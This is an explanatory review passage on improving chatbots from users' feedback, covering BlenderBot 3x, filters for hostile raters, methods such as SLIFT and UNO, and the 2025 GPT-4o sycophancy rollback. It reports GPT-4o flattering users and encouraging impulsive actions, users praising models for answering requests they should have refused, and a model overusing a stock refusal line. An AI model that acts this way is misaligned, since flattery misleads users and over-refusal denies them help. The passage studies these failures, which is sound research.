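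Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months. About 31% of users gave at least one thumb, but they did so in only 19% of conversations and for under 5% of the chatbot's messages. Reviewers then judged a selection of those messages, three to each:

| User's reaction | Share of the chatbot's messages | Reviewers called the message good |
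|---|---|---|
| Liked | 2.26% | 89.7% |
| Disliked as nonsensical | 1.04% | 53.2% |
| Disliked as off topic | 0.85% | 38.4% |
| Disliked for another reason | 0.21% | 70.5% |
| Disliked as inappropriate | 0.10% | 45.8% |
| None | About 95.5% | 82.5% |

Users complained far more often about replies that made no sense or missed the point than about offensive ones. The reviewers rated more than half of the replies that users had marked as nonsensical as good. Some users may have clicked carelessly or maliciously, but users also know what they meant to ask, and a reply can look sensible to a reviewer without answering the question.

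### What retraining changed

The clicks were too sparse to train on directly, so Xu and colleagues trained a reward model to judge the remaining messages. The model matched reviewers' judgements 80.7% of the time when trained on 94,428 thumbs ratings from users, 88.8% when trained on only 22,928 judgements from reviewers, and 89.2% when trained on both. The test favours the reviewers' data, since reviewers also provided the correct answers.

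They then fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter version in several ways. For good messages they used the SFT loss. For bad ones they mostly used the Cringe loss, which compares each token of the bad message with another token that the model considers likely:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cringe}} = -\log \sigma(s^+ - s^-)$$

Here $s^-$ is the score of the bad message's token and $s^+$ is the score of the alternative. The loss is 2.13 if the bad token scores 2 points higher than the alternative and 0.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Training therefore pushes the bad token's score below the alternative's, though no person has said the alternative is good.

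| Added training data | Approved by the reward model | Word overlap with experts' replies (F1 score) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 16.52 |
| All users' messages, imitated | 79.0% | 15.27 |
| All the chatbot's messages, imitated | 84.2% | 16.63 |
| Messages with thumbs from users, with the Cringe loss on disliked ones | 85.1% | 15.22 |
| Messages the reward model approved, imitated | 90.3% | 16.64 |
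| The same, with the Cringe loss on rejected messages | 90.4% | 17.48 |
| The same, after a second round | 94.5% | 17.76 |

Imitating good messages produced nearly all of the first-round gain in the reward model's scores, and penalising bad ones added almost nothing. But the same reward model had also been used to choose the messages. When measured by overlap with experts' replies, imitation barely helped, and the penalty produced most of the gain. Imitating users' messages made the chatbot worse on both measures. This did not happen in the self-feeding experiment, where the chatbot's partners were paid and the program left out their complaints.

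Three rounds with the full-size model produced BlenderBot 3x. Reviewers rated 94.4% of its responses as good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. Users of the public site also liked more of its messages, 3.47% compared with 2.12%, but dislikes fell only from 1.63% to 1.40%. Users called slightly more messages nonsensical, although reviewers found fewer. The users' figures come from only 957 conversations, so small differences may be due to chance.

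A separate safety test shows why a model may need both examples and penalties. Penalising the smaller model's unsafe replies often made it incoherent, apparently because it had too few examples of what to say instead. The researchers then fine-tuned it to respond to unsafe conversations with one stock sentence that called the subject sensitive and suggested another. The model overused the sentence, and its score from the reward model fell from 90.4% to 39.7%. Varying the sentence to mention the subject raised the score to 87.7%. Penalising these replies in harmless conversations brought the score back to 90.4%, and nearly all the responses in the safety test were still safe.

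BlenderBot 3x didn't learn from what users wrote when the chatbot asked how it could have done better. Shi, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade*, had developed a method for using such text. They trained one model to spot unsatisfactory replies and another to correct them, and found that adding the corrected replies to the training data improved the chatbot.

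### Hostile and careless users

Meta classed a BlenderBot 3 conversation as hostile if a safety filter flagged more than 5% of its messages, and about a quarter of conversations met that definition. In those conversations, reviewers rated 45.5% of the users' messages as good, compared with 77.2% of the chatbot's. Hostile users can also deliberately give a thumbs-up to a bad reply or a thumbs-down to a good one.

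In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested ways to filter such feedback. They trained a small classifier on 200 messages, about ten from each simulated user, to tell safe messages from unsafe ones. In the main test, half the users were "trolls" who gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

The per-example filter splits the data into parts, trains a model on all but one, and checks that model's predictions against the labels in the part left out. It removes every message where the two disagree. The per-user filter removes everything from a user whose labels disagree too often. A third method does both, and a softer one gives each message the score

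$$\alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha)\,\bar{f}_{\text{others}}$$

where $f(x)$ is the probability the model gives to the user's label and $\bar{f}_{\text{others}}$ is the average for the same user's other messages. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a doubtful label with $f = 0.6$ scores 0.75 if the user's other labels average 0.9, but only 0.40 if they average 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 would keep the first and drop the second.

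The table gives the classifier's error rate. Careless users added random labels, and deceptive users supplied only unsafe messages that were hard to recognise and marked them all as safe:

| Filter | All users honest | Half are trolls | Half careless | Half deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 16% | 21% |
| Per example | 5% | 19% | 8% | 31% |
| Per user | 6% | 23% | 13% | 38% |
| Both | 5% | 12% | 8% | 28% |
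| Soft score | 4% | 15% | 9% | 30% |
| Perfect removal of bad labels | 4% | 8% | 6% | 5% |

Using both filters removed most of the damage from trolls and did little harm to the classifier when everyone was honest. Removing users entirely worked less well, since even trolls gave some correct labels. Every filter made the classifier worse when users were deceptive. The filters rely on models trained on the same data, which contained no correctly labelled difficult messages.

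Ju and colleagues also found that considering a user's whole record helped to identify bad messages in 81 real BlenderBot 3 conversations, though that test didn't involve false feedback. When the BlenderBot 3x team removed suspicious users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the reward model's accuracy rose only from 80.7% to 82.0%. Such a filter may also remove honest users with unusual tastes, because it relies only on disagreement with the majority.

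### How far this applies to present assistants

The self-feeding chatbot's numbers probably don't generalize, because it chose among existing messages and its gains were already shrinking at 131,000 examples. BlenderBot 3, a much larger model, had more encouraging results. In the FITS test, it gave good replies 64.8% of the time, compared with 43.0% for its base model, OPT-175B, with worked examples in its prompt. This suggests that corrections users gave to small models probably helped a much larger one, though BlenderBot 3 also trained on other conversations.

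It is less certain that users will be willing to answer, because they aren't paid to give detailed corrections as reviewers are. *Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality* (2025) warns that frequent requests for feedback can frustrate users, and describes an alternative in which experts correct conversations afterwards. *Help Without Being Asked* (2026) describes a customer-support system whose developers left out a button for negative feedback because users would press it for reasons too varied to interpret.

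Users may also not know how to answer. *Feedback by Design* (2026) found that chatbot users' feedback often lacked the detail needed to act on it. One participant knew what they wanted but couldn't phrase it in a way the model understood. Unprompted complaints can be incomplete too. In *LiveAsset* (2026), 40.8% of 331 corrective or clarifying messages to coding agents named a fault without stating a requirement. A follow-up question could draw out the missing requirement, but perhaps only if it is more specific than "What should I have said instead?"

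Newer systems still separate satisfactory responses from those that need correction. *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026) trains on a simulated user's reply only when the response needed improvement. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) first has a model decide whether a user's reaction is a clear verdict, and only then has it score the response. Sarcasm, silence and thanks for the effort don't count as clear, so the method doesn't assume that every polite user is satisfied.

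Simulated users can't establish how real users would react. *TellOnce* (2026) compared its simulated user with five researchers who corrected coding agents. The simulated user identified 95% of the cases in which the researchers would make a correction, but its feedback recovered the preference behind the correction only 67% of the time.

Systems can now also use corrections without training on them. *Learning on the Job* (2026) stores feedback as written rules that the system looks up later, and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. A developer can delete a bad rule more easily than undo the effect of training on bad feedback, which matters when some users are hostile.

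In all of these methods, the chatbot asks for help after a failure, whereas the person with the driveway wanted it to ask questions before giving any advice. A chatbot could learn this from corrections too. If that person had told the chatbot that it should have asked how long the driveway was, the correction would have been an example of a clarifying question from someone who knew what information was missing.

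## Users' reactions in chat logs

Most chat logs contain neither explanations of errors, like those users gave BlenderBot 3 when prompted, nor the edits that a writing assistant can record. But users still react to responses by rephrasing their request, pointing out a mistake or saying thank you. Many developers already store these conversations, so the reactions are easy to collect, and they come from the person who wanted the answer. Because users don't write these reactions as training data, developers have to work out what each one means and whether it should affect how the model answers other people.

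### From a complaint to a training example

Suppose that someone asks for a pasta recipe, and the response says to boil the spaghetti for 40 minutes. In 2024, Shachar Don-Yehiya and two co-authors proposed a classification of reactions that later studies have adopted. It has four negative kinds and one positive kind, shown here with invented examples:

| Kind of reaction | Example | What a developer learns |
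|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | "Give me a spaghetti recipe with sensible timings" | Something was missing, and the new wording may reveal what |
| Correction | "Spaghetti takes ten minutes, not 40" | What was wrong and what would be right |
| Complaint without a correction | "That can't be right" | Only that something was wrong |
| Request for clarification | "How much salt goes in the water?" | Which information the response lacked |
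| Praise | "Great, thank you" | The user seems satisfied |

*WildFeedback* (2024) was an early attempt to turn such reactions into training data automatically. A language model marks where users express satisfaction or dissatisfaction in conversations from WildChat. A response that a user complained about becomes the worse response in a preference pair, and a model writes the better one, guided by a summary of what the user wanted. *WildFeedback* reports that fine-tuning on this data brought models closer to users' preferences. Part of the evidence comes from a test in which the judge received a checklist of those preferences.

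A developer can also fine-tune on the better response alone, as ILF does, by pairing the original request with a recipe that says ten minutes. But ILF's reviewers know they are writing criticism and usually try to make it complete.

### Common in conversations, but noisy for training

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, examined conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a dataset from a website where people compare chatbots. They labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. In the 34 WildChat conversations, 30 of the second user messages contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 user messages from the fifth onwards. Praise was rare. The sample is small, and the classification counts a request for more information as negative feedback, so "negative" feedback doesn't always mean the response was bad.

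To detect feedback automatically, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, whole conversations and asked it to label each user message. Only 61% of the messages it marked as feedback were feedback, and it found only 36% of the feedback that human labellers had found. Some of the noise in a training set built this way therefore comes from the detector rather than the users.

Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. When Liu and colleagues read some of them, they found users praising the model for answering requests it should have refused. In the LMSYS data, many of these users were trying to get around the model's safety training. Training on such praise would reinforce bad responses, as would training on the thumbs-up from BlenderBot 3's hostile users.

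Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on complaints. They had GPT-4o-mini write new responses, either from the user's original request alone or from the request, the old response and the user's complaint. They then fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 of these responses at a time, using the ordinary SFT loss. For comparison, they trained models on new responses to randomly chosen requests. They also trained models on the original responses that users had praised or complained about, using KTO, a form of preference training that doesn't need good and bad responses to be paired.

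GPT-4 graded the results on MT-Bench, whose questions are short, and on WildBench, whose questions come from real users and are longer and more complex. Each cell gives the score after training on LMSYS data, then on WildChat data:

| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| KTO on praised and criticised responses | 6.09, 6.15 | 3.88, 5.08 | 21.3, 24.3 | −18.8, 11.7 |
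| SFT, random requests | 6.37, 6.19 | 6.02, 5.96 | 28.9, 28.7 | 49.0, 56.2 |
| SFT, requests that drew complaints, complaint hidden | 6.53, 6.38 | 5.87, 5.77 | 28.7, 28.0 | 49.0, 51.7 |
| SFT, the same requests, complaint shown | 6.68, 6.86 | 5.86, 6.32 | 24.5, 23.4 | 41.5, 31.8 |

Most of the improvement came from imitating GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, whether or not a user had complained. Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint raised three of the four MT-Bench scores and left the other about the same. But it lowered all four WildBench scores, leaving Vicuna below its starting score.

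Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's requests are already clear and detailed, and that training on complaints teaches a model to guess at unspoken wishes instead of following the request. This is plausible because the training examples pair a user's first request with an answer that reflects later complaints. If a user asks for a plot and then for a label on its y-axis, the example pairs the first request with a labelled plot, which is harmless because most people want labels. But if the user had asked for the plot in purple, the example would teach the model to make plots purple for people who never mentioned a colour.

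### The argument over how to measure its value

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that user feedback is useful but that the usual evaluations don't show this. They tested this by asking models to revise faulty responses with and without the user's feedback.

To create responses with known faults, they first damaged good responses to 500 hard questions, mostly about code and mathematics. One kind of damage removed an essential detail. For example, a database command to delete inactive users lost the condition that selected them, so it would have deleted every user. Gemini 3 Flash, a large model, repaired 95.6% of the damaged responses when simulated feedback explained the fix, and 86.3% without feedback. Qwen3-8B, a small model, repaired 77.9% with that feedback and 42.7% without any. In a smaller test, telling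 Qwen3-8B only that something was wrong raised its repair rate by about ten percentage points.

They then took 1,000 complaints from real conversations, after removing those that reflected only one user's taste. Revising with the feedback again worked better:

| | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved the complaint, with feedback | 89% | 53% |
| Resolved the complaint, without feedback | 70% | 26% |
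| Judge preferred the revision made with feedback, where only that one resolved the complaint | 34% | 54% |

The judge in the last row was a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint. It chose the successful revision in 34% of cases, and the rest may include ties, which it could also call. Still, it missed many of the repairs that the feedback had made possible. On the artificial faults, revisions made without feedback contained more changes of style, which may have biased the judge toward those revisions.

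Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspect that a model struggles to recognise a repair that it couldn't have made itself. To test this, they had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of Qwen's revisions, only one of which repaired the artificial fault. Gemini chose correctly 87.7% of the time when it had been able to repair the same fault without feedback, and 72.2% when it had needed feedback. If they are right, a model is most likely to miss the value of the feedback that would teach another model the most.

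Part of this disagreement was already visible in Liu and colleagues' results. On the LMSYS data, they used a reward model to compare GPT-4o-mini's new responses written with and without the user's complaint. The reward model preferred the response written with the complaint only 19% of the time when it wasn't given the complaint, and 48% of the time when it was. So the evaluation mattered a great deal, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues say, but even when given the complaint, the reward model didn't prefer the response written with it more often than not.

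The two experiments also made different comparisons. Liu and colleagues' informed model saw the old response and the complaint, while the other model wrote its response from scratch. A poor draft could have made the informed model's response worse even if the complaint helped. Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave both models the faulty response, so only the feedback differed. Their experiment is therefore the fairer test of what feedback adds to a revision.

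Their evidence from real conversations has a serious weakness, however. Another AI judge decided whether each revision had resolved the complaint. On the artificial faults, it agreed well with people, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81. On real complaints, kappa was only 0.24. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If the judge and a person each said "resolved" 70% of the time, they would agree on 58% of cases by chance, and a kappa of 0.24 would mean that they actually agreed on about 68%.

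This makes the 89% and 70% uncertain, and it affects the 34% and 54% even more. The last two figures cover only cases where the automatic check passed one revision and failed the other. If the check was wrong, the judge's preference may have been right. Human annotators couldn't settle the matter because they found the long revisions too difficult to compare in full. The check also rewards a revision for following the feedback, even if the user was mistaken.

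Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not fine-tune a model either. They expect their findings to hold for training, but a revised response only has to satisfy the user who complained, while a fine-tuned model has to apply the lesson to other users' requests without seeing the complaint. Liu and colleagues found that the feedback could do harm in the second case.

### A wrong cooking time and a wish for a vegan recipe

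Before their test on real conversations, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model remove complaints that shouldn't apply to everyone. Their example is a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. The model kept 47.9% of the complaints. A person who checked 165 of its decisions agreed with 86.1% of them.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, propose a finer method called SLIFT, which splits each message into separate points and sorts them before training. Let $V(x)$ be all the responses that fully satisfy the original request $x$, and let $V(x; c)$ be those that also satisfy the user's point $c$. There are three possibilities:

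- If $V(x; c) = V(x)$, every good response already satisfies the point, so it is a "Fix".
- If $V(x; c)$ is smaller than $V(x)$ but not empty, the point picks out some good responses from others, so it is a "Spec".
- If the point is unclear, contradicts the request or asks for something else, it is "Null", and the model doesn't train on it.

In the pasta recipe example, "Spaghetti takes ten minutes, not 40" is a Fix, because 40 would be wrong in any recipe. "Make it vegan" is a Spec, because a recipe with cheese is a good answer to a request for pasta. "Now write a poem about Naples" is Null. The category depends on the request as well as the comment. If the user had asked for a vegan recipe and received one with cheese, "make it vegan" would be a Fix.

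SLIFT trains two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. The first, the Generalist, learns from the Fixes. It doesn't imitate a rewritten recipe. Instead, at each token of the old response, it learns to predict what the original model would have predicted if it had known about the Fix. For a response $y$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_G = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \left[\text{KL}\big(p^G_t \,\|\, p^H_t\big) + \lambda\,\text{KL}\big(p^G_t \,\|\, p^B_t\big)\right]$$

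where $p^G_t$ is the Generalist's prediction, $p^H_t$ is the original model's prediction with the Fix in its input, and $p^B_t$ is its prediction without it. The second term keeps the Generalist close to its old behaviour where the Fix is irrelevant, and Li and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5. Suppose that before the number of minutes, the original model gives "ten" a probability of 40% and "forty" 60%, and that knowing the Fix changes these to 95% and 5%. The loss is lowest when the Generalist gives "ten" about 86%.

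The second adapter, the Specialist, learns from the Specs by ordinary SFT. It reads a request and the Generalist's response, then either writes "KEEP" or describes an improvement for the Generalist to make. The instructions for building its training examples allow an improvement only if something in the request or response makes it relevant. A bare request for pasta therefore gives the target "KEEP", even though this user wanted a vegan dish, but the target might be different if the request mentioned a menu of plant-based dishes. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the user asked for an email to a manager, and the Specialist suggested making it easier for a busy manager to scan.

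SLIFT keeps one user's wishes from affecting other users, but it doesn't store those wishes for that user. That would require a record of the individual user, such as the stored rules in *Learning on the Job*.

When Li and colleagues used SLIFT to train Qwen3-8B on 15,000 real conversations, its score on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, rose from 82.6% to 86.4%. Ordinary SFT on revised responses lowered the score to 81.8%, which fits Liu and colleagues' finding that complaints can make a model worse at following requests. When SLIFT was used without the "KEEP" examples, the score fell to 72.2%. On held-out requests from the same source as the training data, a reward model rated SLIFT's responses above the originals 78.8% of the time, only slightly more often than the untrained model's (77.4%).

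The comparison with SFT isn't fully controlled, because Li and colleagues trained the SFT model with a learning rate 25 times as high and for up to eight passes through the data instead of two. Comparing versions of SLIFT is a better check. On a separate benchmark with simulated users, the full method averaged 55.9. Discarding the Specs lowered the average to 51.9, and sending them through the Generalist along with the Fixes lowered it to 52.3, so treating personal wishes as general rules was hardly better than ignoring them.

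### Training on logs without trusting all of them

Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*, start instead from the concern that a model can't easily distinguish an unexpected complaint that contains valuable information it lacks from one that is nonsense. The difficulty arises for much the same reason that Don-Yehiya and colleagues' judge missed good repairs.

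Their system, UNO, works in several steps:

1. A language model turns each user's reaction into short rules. If a user complains that a news report on a scientific paper is too technical, the rules might be to use accessible language and to emphasise the paper's effect on society.
2. The model revises its old response to follow the rules, which gives a preference pair.
3. A program groups conversations that have similar requests and similar rules.
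4. The model tries to predict the rules from each request alone. The distance between its predictions and the real rules is the "cognitive gap".
5. If a group's average gap is small, UNO trains an adapter to answer such requests directly, using DPO and an SFT loss on the revised responses. It keeps the adapter only if its answers beat the original model's often enough in a test.
6. If the gap is large or the adapter fails the test, UNO uses SFT to train a critic that predicts the rules. The original model then drafts a response, reads the critic's advice and revises.

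Wang and colleagues justify the fourth step with Bayes' rule. If half of all feedback is useful, and useful feedback is nine times as likely as noise to have a small gap, then only 10% of the feedback with a small gap is noise. Where the gap is large, they assume that useful feedback and noise look the same, so half of it is still noise. The calculation is correct, but the result depends mostly on the assumption that noise rarely has a small gap compared with useful feedback. That assumption could fail, because feedback based on a common misunderstanding could be easy to predict and still be wrong.

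Don-Yehiya and colleagues value feedback because the model couldn't have predicted it, whereas UNO uses such feedback most cautiously. It trains a critic on that feedback rather than an adapter that answers directly. Bad advice from a critic does less damage than bad answers from an adapter, because the original model still writes the final response.

Wang and colleagues tested UNO on two models and four types of task, and it improved all eight average scores. Plain SFT on the same revised responses improved only three. On tasks with long inputs and short answers, plain SFT lowered the score of the 14-billion-parameter phi-4 from 46.5 to 39.0, while UNO raised it to 52.6. Separating the conversations into groups mattered, since one version without this step did worse than the untrained model on tasks with short inputs and long answers.

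These scores come from MemoryBench, a benchmark that several of UNO's developers helped create and in which a language model simulates the user. Li and colleagues also used it to compare SLIFT's versions, and they measured how its simulated feedback differs from that of real users. Another language model rated 97.0% of the simulated users' first reactions as relevant, well-founded, specific and actionable, compared with 50.4% for real users. Wang and colleagues report that UNO also beat the other methods on real conversations, but a reward model judged that comparison.

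### How a polite goodbye can ruin a model

UNO and SLIFT update a model once or twice, but a deployed model might learn from its users every day. *Learning through Discernment* simulates this with very small models that work during the day and train on the day's accepted attempts at night. In most of the experiments, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters tries to buy products from an online shop to fill simulated customers' requests. Its score starts at about 13 out of 100. When the true outcome of each purchase determines which attempts it trains on, the score reaches about 62 within a week and stays there.

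Without that information, the training examples have to be chosen some other way. When the model judged its own attempts, its average score rose to 55 after one week but fell to 27 after two. The study then had a separate model choose the examples by reading only the customer's request and reaction. In one test, three of five runs collapsed after the first night. The model had failed to buy anything, and the customers had thanked it for trying and left. The separate model counted their thanks as approval and selected the failed attempts as training examples. One to three of these were enough to cause the collapse because each run had so few training examples at that point.

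The next version of the separate model first checks whether a reaction is a clear verdict. It mistook only 1.0% of polite complaints and goodbyes for success, compared with 15.8% before. The test was not quite fair, because the instructions used to train the model included an example almost identical to one of the simulated goodbyes. Four of its five runs stayed close to the best possible result for two weeks. But clear praise was rare, so they gained only about two lessons a day. By day 60, their scores had fallen to between 9 and 22. At most 10% of their lessons had been failures, and the study did not identify the cause of the decline.

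Users' reactions can also be clear and sincere but wrong. In a second test, the model worked in customer service, where customers couldn't see whether it had changed a booking or issued a refund. They often thanked it for things it hadn't done. The separate model classified their thanks correctly, but 80% of the resulting training examples were failures. After training on them, a 1.7-billion-parameter model solved 4% of the test tasks, down from 23%. Even training only on real successes lowered the score to 13%, apparently because most of the successes involved airline bookings and the model got worse at other tasks.

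These results show a risk in one way of learning, but they don't predict how ChatGPT would behave. The models were tiny, the customers were all simulated, and in the online shop the model had to learn little more than how to complete a purchase. The models that didn't learn from the true outcome also got second attempts and some preference training, so the choice of training examples wasn't the only difference. But treating politeness as a sign of success is a mistake with a model of any size, because a user who can't check an answer may thank a chatbot for a wrong one, and the log will look the same as if the answer had been right.

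### Approval and flattery in GPT-4o

The best-known failure of user approval happened in ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

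According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that users' ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because they can favour agreeable responses.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Someone shares a weak business plan. The main reward is 0.8 for an honest response and 0.6 for a flattering one, while the reward based on users' ratings is 0.5 for the honest response and 0.9 for the flattering one. If users' ratings make up 10% of the total, the honest response scores higher, by 0.77 to 0.63. If they make up 40%, the flattering response scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68. OpenAI hasn't published the real weights.

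User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. The new version did well in OpenAI's automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests before release measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

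The incident is evidence that users favor flattery when they rate responses, but it doesn't show an effect of SFT, because the ratings were used in reinforcement learning. A developer who chose SFT examples by their thumbs-up ratings would start with the same bias, but nobody has shown that the resulting model would be as flattering. Reinforcement learning can amplify a small preference for flattery over many updates, whereas a single round of SFT can only copy the flattery already in the chosen responses.
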